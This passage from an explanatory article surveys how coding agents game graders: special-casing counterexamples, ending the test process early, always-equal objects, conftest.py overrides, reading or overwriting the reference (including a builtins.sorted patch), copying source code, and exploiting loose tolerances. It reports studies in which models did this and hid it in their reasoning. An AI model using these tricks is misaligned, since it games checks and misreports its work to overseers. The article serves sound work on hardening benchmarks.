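The submitted program opened no private files, so a scan for forbidden file access would have found nothing. The paper recommends drawing seeds from a cryptographic source with too many possible values to search. Hiding an ordinary seed would have stopped the first agent but not the second.

*SimHack* (2026) deliberately uses a fixed list of known inputs. One of its training environments prompts a model for the most minimalist code that passes the examples in the problem statement, and gives full reward for passing them. *SimHack* counts a solution as a hack only if it passes all the examples and none of the hidden tests. This definition avoids false alarms but leaves out partial failures. A sort that dropped duplicates would not count, because it would still pass the hidden tests whose inputs have no duplicates.

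### Special-casing the counterexample

Shrinking gives the agent a small failing input, which is easy to turn into a special case. After the quicksort fails on [0, 0], an agent could add two lines at the top of the function:

```python
    if items == [0, 0]:
        return [0, 0]
```

On the next run, Hypothesis replays the stored input, which now passes, and removes it from the database. It then draws new lists and soon finds another with a repeat, such as [4, 0, 4, 9]. This time shrinking ends at [1, 1], because [0, 0] no longer fails. The agent could add a branch for [1, 1] too, but 69,760 lists of five digits contain a repeat.

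If the runner only replays stored failures, an agent can pass by adding one branch for the shrunk counterexample, [0, 0]. With a fixed seed, that branch may not be enough, because the runner draws the original failing list again and the agent has to special-case that list too. Agents hardcode answers to visible example tests, but nobody appears to have reported an agent special-casing a shrunk counterexample.

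Hypothesis also lets programmers mark an `@example` input as an expected failure, to confirm that a test can detect a known problem. An agent could mark [0, 0] this way so that its failure no longer makes the test fail. Random lists would still expose the bug. If someone later fixed the quicksort, the test would fail because the marked example would now pass.

### Small counterexamples as feedback

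The same small counterexample can also help an agent write correct code. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Property-Generated Solver, a system in which one model writes a program and another tests it. The testing model derives properties from the problem description and discards any that contradict the public example tests. It then creates 64 inputs per round and picks the failing input with the fewest tokens. The first model receives that input, the wrong output and the violated property, and has up to five attempts to repair the program.

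Property-Generated Solver has the same aim as shrinking, but it chooses the shortest failing input from a pool instead of reducing one. On the easier problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest tasks, feedback with the shortest input raised the success rate by an average of 13.2 percentage points across three models, compared with 9.1 points for the longest. The difference was smaller on some other benchmarks, such as HumanEval, where the shortest input raised the rate by 7.0 points and the longest by 6.1.

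Stating the broken property in the feedback also helped. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, one round of feedback with the expected output raised the success rate from 28.1% to 32.0%. Feedback that described the same failure as a broken property raised it to 36.2%. With the full system, DeepSeek-R1-32B rose from 64.4% to 76.5% on LiveCodeBench as a whole.

These scores come from private tests, so a branch for one failing input would rarely have improved them. The gains therefore suggest that the models usually made more general repairs, although He and colleagues did not count how often the models added special cases. An agent has less reason to look for a general repair if it can earn its reward by passing the counterexample alone.

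### Custom shrinkers

The runner starts shrinking only after it finds a failure, so a bad shrinker normally can't turn a failure into a pass. But it can make the failure misleading in tools such as the original QuickCheck, where programmers write their own shrinking methods.

Suppose a function merges two sorted lists and loses duplicates. If the shrinker proposes unsorted lists, the runner may report a failure on an input the function was never meant to handle. A developer could then dismiss a real bug as a false alarm. Shrinking can also move from one bug to another, so the report shows a minor problem and hides a serious one. Hypothesis reduces this risk by reporting several distinct failures from the same run, but users can turn that off.

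A shrinker could also run for so long that the test times out. *A pathological example for test-case reduction* (2018) explains that shrinking is a local search through an enormous number of possible inputs, and that someone can construct a case where each small reduction leads to another. This is rare in ordinary use, perhaps because property-based testing tools tend to find small failures to begin with. If a grader ignored tests that timed out, an agent could use such a case to hide a failure.

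These shrinker tactics are hypothetical. No published report appears to describe an agent gaming a shrinker, and an agent that can edit the shrinker often has easier ways to pass.

### Tampering with the test harness

The harness is the software that runs the candidate and records the result. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied three ways to manipulate it, following earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025):

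- **Early exit.** The candidate ends the whole test process with a status that means success before pytest records a failed assertion.
- **Objects that equal everything.** The candidate returns an object with its own definition of equality, which always answers "true". Comparing it with the output of Python's sorted function would succeed. The quicksort property test is harder to fool this way because it looks at the individual elements.
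- **Runner configuration.** The candidate comes with a `conftest.py` file that changes failed results to passes before pytest reports them.

Hu and colleagues trained four small open-weight models on contest problems and rewarded them for passing pytest tests. In one set of experiments, the models first read synthetic documents about the testing environment, but the instructions during reinforcement learning did not mention reward hacking. All four learned at least one of the tricks. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly exited early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the configuration file.

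In another set, the instructions described the tricks. Pass rates in pytest rose while the rate of correct solutions stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced their use but did not prevent it. The models' written reasoning also did not reliably reveal the hacking. In the experiments with synthetic documents, Gemma and Llama hid or disguised nearly all of their hacks, and the two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of theirs.

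The configuration trick may spread more easily because configuration files look like ordinary test infrastructure. When Claude Opus 4.7 received ten passing submissions from the Qwen model as reference code for other tasks, 84.9% of its own submissions were confirmed hacks. With ten submissions from Gemma, which mostly exited early, 18.6% were. GPT-5.5 almost never copied either trick.

Larger benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to find flaws in a benchmark and write a program that exploits them. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

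A nine-line `conftest.py` was enough to game SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark restores its original test files before grading but leaves new files in place, so pytest loads the agent's configuration and reports passes. Researchers built these exploits to demonstrate what is possible, and BenchJack could read the grading code, so the scores don't measure how often agents cheat.

Agents do attack unprotected graders. *Harmony Harness* (2026) presents a system in which agents improve the software that controls other agents. It deliberately removed two safeguards: the container around each evaluation and the automatic restoration of protected files. The agent immediately targeted the evaluation script, and the run then reported 100% on every measure.

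Blocking one exploit at a time often fails. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched for exploits again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the patched benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame designs in which the agent and the grader share an environment, a problem that patches to the grading code can't fix.

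Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on Terminal-Bench in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They told Gemini 3.1 Pro to replace the system's command shell with a program that writes a passing score. This worked in 78% of attempts before they hardened the grader and 68% afterward, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why a separate process helps

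A safer design runs the candidate in one process and checks its answers in another. For the quicksort, the checking process generates a list and sends it to the candidate as text. The checking process then converts the candidate's text reply to an ordinary list of integers and tests the properties on that list.

If the candidate exits early, it returns no answer, and the checker counts that as a failure. An object that equals everything has no effect because the checker never calls its equality method. The object could control the text it prints, but it would pass only by printing an acceptable answer. A `conftest.py` file from the agent has no effect if the checker doesn't run pytest on the agent's files.

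Hu and colleagues audited their models with a similar evaluator, which called each solution in an isolated process, without pytest, and compared the answers as text. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed in pytest and failed in the isolated evaluator.

Running the checker in a separate process also protects the input. In the original quicksort test, a function could satisfy both properties by emptying the caller's list and returning an empty list, because the test compares the output with the list after the function has changed it. A separate checker still has its own copy of the original list.

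A candidate can also return an object that imitates an array of numbers, or one that postpones the calculation until the grader inspects it. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code that runs on AI chips, therefore requires actual numerical outputs before it compares them.

The two processes also need separate files and permissions. FrontierSWE, another benchmark in Wang and colleagues' audit, reads the final score from a file the agent can write. Their exploit puts a winning score there in advance and replaces the Python program that would otherwise overwrite it.

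A separate process does not stop a candidate from hardcoding answers. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen models passed some tests even in the isolated evaluator, mainly by hardcoding the test cases.

Strict isolation can also reject legitimate code. On KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU programs, Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to patch the grader until it blocked every attack in their test set. Two of the new defenses broke legitimate programs. One ran each measurement in a new thread, which made some programs lose access to a math library they had set up earlier. With both defenses in place, only 22% of Claude Opus 4.7's legitimate solutions passed. The pass rate rose after Gemini 3 Flash was shown a legitimate program that failed and removed the two defenses.

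## What happens when the agent can reach or write the reference?

A differential check only tests whether the candidate agrees with the reference. If the candidate gets its answers from the reference, the two agree on every input, however many the runner draws. They also agree if the agent changes the reference to match the candidate's mistakes, or writes a reference that contains the same mistakes.

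| Case | In the quicksort check | Is the output right? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate calls the reference | The function just returns `sorted(items)` | Yes | Observed in agents |
| The candidate reads the reference's answer | It finds the sorted list in the grader's memory | During grading | Observed in agents |
| The agent changes the reference | It replaces `sorted` with the faulty quicksort | No | Possible; an agent has replaced another part of a grader |
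| The agent writes the reference | Its second sorting function also drops repeats | No | Possible; people have made such shared mistakes by accident |

### Calling the reference

Most of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. In KernelBench, a model receives a working PyTorch program and has to write a faster version in lower-level code. The grader runs both programs on random inputs and compares their outputs and speeds. A submission that calls the original PyTorch code always gives the right answer.

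The equivalent for the quicksort is a function whose only line is `return sorted(items)`. Random inputs can't reveal a bug in it because it sorts correctly, and a programmer who only needed a sorted list would be right to use it. It counts as gaming only if the task was to write a new sorting function. To enforce that requirement, the grader has to check how the function gets its answers.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used reinforcement learning to train models on KernelBench tasks. In early experiments, small models such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 often relied on the reference in one of three ways:

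- **Copying.** The model submitted the PyTorch code unchanged.
- **Falling back.** It wrote a faulty kernel inside a block that catches errors, and called PyTorch whenever the kernel failed.
- **Inheriting.** It wrote a class containing its own kernel, then a second class with the same name that took everything from the reference. Python uses the later definition, so the kernel never ran.

The training method amplified these tricks. A wrong kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch, so a copy of the reference scored about 1.3. Training drew 16 answers per task and rated each by subtracting the group's average score from its score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If k of the 16 answers pass with equal scores, each passing answer is rated √((16 − k)/k), which is 1 when half pass and about 3.9 when only one does. On a task too hard for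 the model, the only passing answer might be a copied reference, and training would then reinforce it strongly.

Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which could solve more tasks without cheating. It still took a partial shortcut on tasks that combine several operations, rewriting the easy ones and leaving the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that contained PyTorch's neural network functions, an error-catching block or the Python keyword `pass`.

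Such bans are crude. A correct kernel could lose its reward for using `pass`, an ordinary keyword with legitimate uses. A list of forbidden names can also be incomplete. For instance, `torch.relu(x)` computes the same result as a function in the `torch.nn` module but doesn't contain that name.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, found more elaborate versions when they trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a GPU programming language. They identified six hacks.

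| Hack | What the submitted code does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operator directly |
| Identity kernel | Calls PyTorch, then runs a custom kernel that only copies the result |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs |
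| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it |

All six can earn reward. A wrong kernel scored 0, while a correct one scored 1/(1 + e^(0.8 − s)), where s is its speed relative to PyTorch's own compiler. A submission that left all the work to PyTorch and matched the compiler's speed would score about 0.55 out of a possible 1. Even an extremely slow correct answer would score 0.31.

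Tehrani and colleagues used two defenses. The first was a program that traced every name the submission's main class refers to, directly or through other functions, and rejected the submission if none was a custom kernel. This should catch a forgotten kernel, or a baseline kernel with no custom code. The other four hacks all refer to a custom kernel somewhere, so they can pass. In a ghost optimization, for example, the trace finds the kernel's name in a branch that never runs.

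The researchers relied on GPT-5 as a judge to catch those four, with a list of known hacks and an extra category for new ones. The judge was the same model they were training, so it might miss the kinds of tricks the trained model would invent.

### Reading the answer

In one of METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 copied the reference's answer without running the reference. The task was to write a fast kernel that computes running totals. The grader had already computed the correct answer and stored it in a variable to compare with the kernel's output. A Python function can inspect the variables of the functions that called it, so o3's function searched for the stored answer and returned it.

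o3 also tampered with the timing. GPUs work in the background, so a fair timer has to wait until they finish. o3 disabled the waiting step, and its solution then seemed almost infinitely fast. If the function found no stored answer, it turned the waiting step back on and ran a real kernel, so someone who tried it outside the grader might have noticed nothing wrong.

Fresh random inputs would not have stopped this, because the grader computes an answer for each new input and the candidate function can read that answer. Running the function in a separate process would have kept it from reading the grader's variables.

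A candidate can also pick up the reference's answer by accident. Baronio and colleagues found a bug in KernelBench's grader, which ran the reference just before the candidate. The candidate could then reuse the memory that held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass, because the rest of that memory already held the correct values. They fixed the bug by running the candidate first.

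### Changing the reference

Running the candidate first creates a different risk if both programs receive the same list. As in the property test, the candidate could empty the list and return an empty one. The reference would then sort an empty list, so the outputs would match on every input. Giving each program its own copy prevents this.

A candidate that shares a process with the test could also replace the reference itself:

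```python
import builtins
builtins.sorted = quicksort
```

After these lines run, a test that calls `sorted` gets the faulty quicksort instead. On [0, 0], the candidate and the reference both return [0], so the test passes.

Both tricks are hypothetical, but METR caught o3 using the second one on another part of a grader. In a task involving programming contest problems, o3 replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reports success. It then submitted a trivial program for every problem and got a perfect score.

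### When the agent has to run the reference

Some tasks require the agent to use the reference. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents have to write new programs that behave the same way as 200 existing ones, which range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. For each task, the agent gets the compiled program and its documentation, but no source code. It learns what the original does by running it, so the researchers can't hide the reference.

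The tests stay hidden. An agent wrote them by running the original on many inputs and recording its behavior, and the median task has 770 tests. This is a differential check with stored answers. The original defines correct behavior, so a faithful copy must also reproduce its bugs, at least where a test covers them.

In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested on ProgramBench passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Within a week, Lieret reported the first complete solution in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (2026). GPT-5.5 solved the same task at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists what appears to be that model's ProgramBench score, 7%, which ranks third among 66 models and would correspond to 14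 of the 200 tasks.

Agents rarely succeed honestly, which gives them an incentive to copy the original program. In early trials, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out which public project a program came from and downloaded its source code. Yang and colleagues then measured how often this happens by giving four models unrestricted internet access and telling them not to cheat. Nine language model judges, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, read the log of each attempt. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if at least five judges classified it that way.

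| Model | Tasks flagged as cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% |

For the three models with the highest violation rates, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the violations. Some agents cloned the project from GitHub, while others installed it through a package manager and read the copy on disk. More tests would not have caught these agents, since copied source code behaves just like the original.

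The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these three models' tasks. Some disagreement is almost inevitable with nine judges. If each independently got 5% of tasks wrong, at least one would dissent on about 37% of them (1 − 0.95⁹). But agreement corrected for chance was only 0.57, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

Many of the disputes were about what counts as cheating. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that the original program uses. Five judges called this cheating, and four said the libraries were not the program itself. On another task, the same model read the project's published documentation online, which four judges called cheating and five did not. The reported rates therefore depend partly on how the judges defined cheating.

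### Wrappers, copied binaries and memory

Yang and colleagues concluded that they should block internet access altogether. They also removed the project's history, built the original in a separate environment so that no traces of its source code remained, and set its file permissions so that agents could run it but not read it. Some agents had submitted a wrapper, a short program that passes every request to the original. To stop this, the grader deletes any identical copy of the original before testing, using each file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, to find copies.

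Later reports suggest these measures are incomplete. According to Snorkel AI (2026), the ProgramBench team found agents reward hacking even with the internet blocked. In Snorkel AI's own tests on a different coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recognizing it was being tested in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Agents that recognized the benchmark tended to look for ways to cheat, most often by searching for an existing solution.

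Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, give the most detailed account of how agents misuse the reference on ProgramBench. They identified 96 runs that broke the rules and sorted the hacks into seven types, three of which reuse the compiled original:

- **Wrapper.** The submission starts the original program and passes the work to it.
- **Precompiled code.** The agent builds a compiled copy of the original, or of its library, into the submission.
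- **Disguised copy.** The agent extracts the original, for example from the computer's memory while it runs, and then encodes or encrypts it so that its hash no longer matches.

The disguised copy defeats two of ProgramBench's safeguards. Blocking access to the file does not protect the program's contents in memory. Deleting files whose hash matches the original's stops only agents that make an exact copy, because changing even one byte changes the hash.

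The remaining types are downloading and building the source code, reading it online, reproducing it from memory, and hiding a program in the wrong language behind a thin layer of the right one. A run could involve several types, and the judge counted attempts whether or not they raised the score.

The 96 runs don't give a typical rate of cheating. Fifty-five came from two programs that the researchers chose partly because agents cheat on them less often. The other 41 came from extra tasks that the researchers left out of their accuracy results because agents cheat on them so much. The rate also varied by model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted hacks in most of its runs.

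Salle and colleagues also tested whether agents break the rules because they forget them. When an agent runs out of room for its record of the work so far, it replaces the record with a summary and continues from there. The first summary dropped about one of the three anti-cheating rules on average. Before the next summary, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that had been dropped and 0.3% of those that had been kept, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forgetting can't explain most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations, since 10 of its 12 offending runs broke a rule before the first summary.

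Access controls can't stop a model from using what it remembers. Salle and colleagues describe agents that had no network access but reproduced the original's structure and exact file names, apparently from training data. Yang and colleagues tried to make memorized code less useful by requiring a different programming language from the original's. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others barely changed. The Claude models may have relied on memory, or the new language may just have suited them less well.

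### When the agent writes the reference

If no trusted program exists, a developer can ask an agent to write a simple, slow version to serve as the reference. Comparing the two versions can catch slips in either one, but it can't catch a misunderstanding that both share. Suppose an agent thinks that a sorting function should return each distinct value once. It might write this reference:

```python
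def reference_sort(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

This function shares no code with the faulty quicksort and uses a different method, but it also drops repeated elements, so the two agree on every list of integers. Comparing them can't catch the bug, however many inputs are tested, and a correct quicksort would fail the check. The two theorem provers that Claessen and Hughes compared also shared an unjustified assumption.

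Even programs written separately tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program written to a given specification fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If the programs' failures were unrelated, only the first term would remain. Suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, and that each program independently fails on half of these and on no others. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures were unrelated across all inputs, both would fail on 0.01% of them, but here both fail on 0.5%, 50 times as many.

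John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile defense system. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program. The programs were good individually, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on some inputs eight did. That was far more than chance would produce if the failures were independent.

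The result challenged N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. Critics, including Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed the approach, objected that the experiment's development process was not careful enough. Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990. A better process would probably leave fewer faults, but that alone would not make the remaining ones independent.

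A differential check misses a joint failure when both programs give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the check still reports a problem. Knight and Leveson counted all cases where programs failed on the same input, whether or not their outputs matched, so their figures don't directly measure how many bugs a comparison between two programs would miss.

Language models may share more mistakes than separate teams of people do, because they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

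The 60% figure doesn't apply to code because it comes from multiple-choice questions, where two models can easily pick the same wrong option by chance. A program can go wrong in many more ways. But when one agent writes both the candidate and the reference, it is likely to repeat any misreading of the task in both. An example worked out by hand from the specification, such as [0, 0] for the quicksort, could expose a mistake that random comparisons between the two programs would miss.

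## How does a loose comparison accept wrong output?

If its comparator is too loose, a differential check can pass wrong output even when the reference is correct and the agent can't access it. Exact equality is the strictest rule, but correct programs often fail it, so testers allow some differences. Each allowance also lets some wrong programs pass. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Why correct outputs differ | Usual allowance | A wrong program that passes |
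|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Accept small numerical differences | An interest calculation that is always slightly too low |
| Results can come in any order | Sort both outputs before comparing | A sorting function that returns its input unchanged |
| Results can come in any order | Compare the outputs as sets | The faulty quicksort |
| The output contains the current time | Ignore all dates | An invoice with the wrong due date |
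| Several answers are valid | Compare only the length of a route | A program that prints the right length and an impossible route |

Rounding causes the most trouble because it affects almost all decimal arithmetic. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, so a new kernel will usually add the numbers in a different order from the reference and get a slightly different total.

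### The rule behind torch.allclose

Most checks of GPU kernels use PyTorch's *torch.allclose*, which compares two arrays number by number. If cᵢ is a value from the candidate and rᵢ the matching value from the reference, the function accepts the output when, for every i,

|cᵢ − rᵢ| ≤ atol + rtol × |rᵢ|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, is the same for every value, while the relative tolerance, rtol, allows larger errors on larger values. If both are 0.01, a correct value of 100 allows an error of 1.01, or about 1%. A correct value of 0.001 allows an error of about 0.01, ten times the value.

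A candidate that returns only zeros has an error of |rᵢ| on each value, so it passes whenever every correct value is within atol of zero, whatever the kernel was meant to compute. The default atol is 10⁻⁸, but KernelBench sets both tolerances to 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for 16-bit numbers.

### A softmax that does almost no work

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, checked 60 of KernelBench's single-operation problems for comparisons loose enough to accept wrong output. An output of all zeros passes on four of them with 16-bit numbers and on two with 32-bit numbers.

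| Problem | Largest correct value | Zeros pass at 10⁻⁴ | Zeros pass at 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row in this problem has 393,216 entries, so the average correct value is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The 16-bit tolerance of 10⁻² is nearly 4,000 times as large. Any entry from 0 to 0.01 passes, so a row can pass with a sum anywhere from 0 to more than 3,900.

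Two wrong kernels passed in Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments. One split each row into chunks of 1,024 entries and applied softmax to each chunk separately. Each of the row's 384 chunks added up to 1, so the row added up to 384 instead of 1. The benchmark scored this kernel as 1.74 times faster than the baseline, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days.

The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output, and its rows added up to 0.0026. It scored 283 times faster than the baseline. The researchers investigated it only because no kernel could move that much data so quickly. A separate anti-cheating check searched the code for calls to existing libraries, but neither kernel made any.

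Agarwal and colleagues call these kernels exploits, but they did not train any models in their study, so nothing was being optimized to pass the check. Both kernels could be ordinary programming mistakes. Training on the same scores could reinforce such mistakes. Baronio and colleagues used a reward of 0.3 plus the speedup for KernelBench. Under that reward, the nearly empty softmax would score about 283, while a correct kernel with the median verified speedup in Agarwal and colleagues' study, 1.235, would score about 1.5.

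PyTorch's own testing function has a smaller default absolute tolerance than KernelBench, but it would not fix the softmax problem because every correct softmax value is still smaller than that tolerance. According to PyTorch, the default is 10⁻⁵ for 32-bit numbers and for bfloat16, the 16-bit format in these experiments.

### Reduced precision and cached results

An agent can also exploit the tolerance deliberately by writing a kernel that does less accurate arithmetic. A standard 16-bit number is accurate to about one part in 2,000, and a 32-bit number to about one part in 17 million, but 16-bit arithmetic is usually faster. If a task asks for 32-bit results, the kernel can compute in 16 bits and convert the answer at the end, and a loose comparison will accept the result.

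For *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had agents optimize 235 GPU problems taken from real AI models. They rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for reward hacking. The most common exploit was reducing numerical precision, which 259 of the rejected submissions did. Most of the rest distorted the timing, for example by replacing the timer or hiding work from it.

Reduced precision can be legitimate, since some problems don't need 32-bit accuracy. Lin and colleagues allow it if the result meets tight tolerances and the input and output have the required number formats. Under that rule, whether reduced precision counts as an exploit depends partly on the comparator.

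A loose tolerance can accept the answer to a different input. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to speed up KernelBench programs. Some of the model's programs stored each result under the memory address of its input, then returned that result when a new input arrived at the same address. In a few cases, the old result was close enough to the correct one to fall within the tolerance and pass.

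Li and colleagues do not name these problems, but computing an average is an obvious candidate. The average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 typically changes by only about 0.0004 from one input to the next. A program could therefore compute the first average, return it for every later input, and pass at a tolerance of 0.01. Testing more random inputs of the same kind would hardly help catch this, because their averages would all be close to 0.5.

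To limit the damage from such tricks, Li and colleagues capped unusually high rewards so that one suspicious speedup couldn't dominate training. They also had another model inspect any program whose reward jumped.

### Wrong kernels that survived more tests

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models on KernelBench and added hidden tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs exposed a shortcut by GPT-5.5 on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The original inputs were never negative, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input unchanged if it had the exact shape of the test data, and computed ReLU otherwise. It was measured at 374 times faster than PyTorch. No tolerance could have caught this on the original inputs, because the output was exactly right.

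The researchers then audited the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both flagged six of them, and a manual review confirmed four as hacks. Two of the four passed because their errors were smaller than the tolerance of 0.001.

One was a kernel by Kimi K2.6 that computed a hinge loss, a measure of how badly a set of predictions fits its targets. The predictions formed a square table with 32,768 rows and columns, and each column had its own target of 1 or −1. The kernel applied each target to a row instead. But the output is a single average over about a billion entries, and each target affects 32,768 of them whether it is applied to a row or a column. For the original random inputs, the right and wrong averages typically differ by about 0.00001.

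A tolerance ten times tighter would therefore still have accepted the kernel. An input whose predictions depend on their column's target would have exposed it, because using the row's target would then give a clearly different average. *KernelBench-Verified* describes the kernel as exploiting the test inputs, but confusing rows with columns is also a common mistake, and a square table makes it hard to notice.

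In the other hack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the starting state of an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step. The reference starts from random numbers, but the kernel starts from zeros. After 512 steps, the starting state had almost no effect on the output. The change saved about 2% of the running time, and the researchers call the case borderline.

They removed the test inputs from the prompts for all four problems and generated new kernels, none of which repeated the hacks. Four problems are too few to show that removing the inputs always works. The count of four hacks may also understate how much code was wrong. Claude flagged eight more kernels that used incorrect algebra but whose results happened to fall within the tolerance. The researchers did not count these because GPT-5.5 had not flagged them too.

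### Text and program state

Text comparators usually normalize both outputs first to remove differences that shouldn't matter, but this can also hide errors. For example, a comparator that deletes all spaces turns the lists "1 23" and "12 3" into "123", so it accepts either one when the other is correct.

A comparison that ignores a field also accepts wrong output, since the candidate can put anything there. For timestamps, a tester can often give both programs the same simulated clock and compare the full output. When several answers are valid, the tester can check the answer's properties instead. For a shortest route, the tester would check that every step exists and that the total length matches the reference's.

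Programs can also change memory without printing anything, and comparing all of that memory is rarely practical. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) tested models that turn compiled programs back into C source code. They ran each original function and its reconstruction on the same generated inputs, then compared the return values, the bytes written and the global variables.

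Liu and colleagues left the heap, where programs keep data they create as they run, out of their comparison, along with the stack and the processor's registers, because recompiling a program can change how it arranges them. They also masked memory addresses, which can differ between correct programs. If a C version of the faulty quicksort created a new list on the heap and returned its address, this comparison could miss the lost duplicates. They therefore describe their match rate as an upper bound.

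On two of the function sets, a difference also counted only if it appeared again in four repeat runs. This rule prevents false alarms from unstable memory contents, but it accepts a program that goes wrong only some of the time.

Even this partial comparison caught errors that simpler ones missed. Among 12,133 reconstructions that passed every test from existing datasets, 4.9% behaved differently on the new inputs, usually by giving a different output without crashing. For functions with known security flaws, one system produced 183 reconstructions that compiled. Ten of them crashed where the original did but changed an output or a global variable, so a comparison that checked only for crashes would have accepted them. The results show how often the comparison can miss mistakes, but they don't measure how often models exploit it, because nobody rewarded these systems for passing it.

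### Better checks for the softmax

Agarwal and colleagues propose three kinds of check to replace the absolute tolerance.

Relative error compares the size of the mistake with the size of the correct output. They require

‖c − r‖ / ‖r‖ < 0.02,

where ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. An output of all zeros has a relative error of 1 and fails, however small the correct values are. They also require the largest single error to be below 5% of the largest correct value.

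Another check measures how much of the output the kernel filled in and compares that with the reference. The last check tests a property of the operation, such as the rule that softmax rows add up to one. The table shows the result of each check on the two wrong kernels and on a hypothetical third that ignores its input and writes 1/393,216 everywhere.

| Check | Softmax on chunks | 0.3% of output written | 1/393,216 everywhere |
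|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench's 16-bit tolerance | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Relative error | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Share of output written | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Rows add up to one | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Agarwal and colleagues say that any one of the three would have caught both real kernels. But the chunked softmax must have filled its whole output for its rows to add up to 384, so checking the share of the output written could not have exposed it. They also say that properties like the row sum can't hold by accident, which may be true, but the constant kernel shows that an agent could satisfy the row sum on purpose.

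Relative error catches all three kernels but can miss other wrong output. Suppose one correct value is 1,000 and a hundred others are 1. A kernel that gets the large value right and returns zero for the rest has a relative error of 1%, and its largest single error is 0.1% of the largest value. It stays within both limits even though 100 of its 101 values are wrong.

SOL-ExecBench rejects outputs that are all zero when the reference's output is not. This check would not have caught the kernel that wrote 0.3% of its output. The benchmark also sets a separate tolerance for each workload, which would help more. For 16-bit and 32-bit problems, Lin and colleagues run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance it needs, and add a 25% margin.

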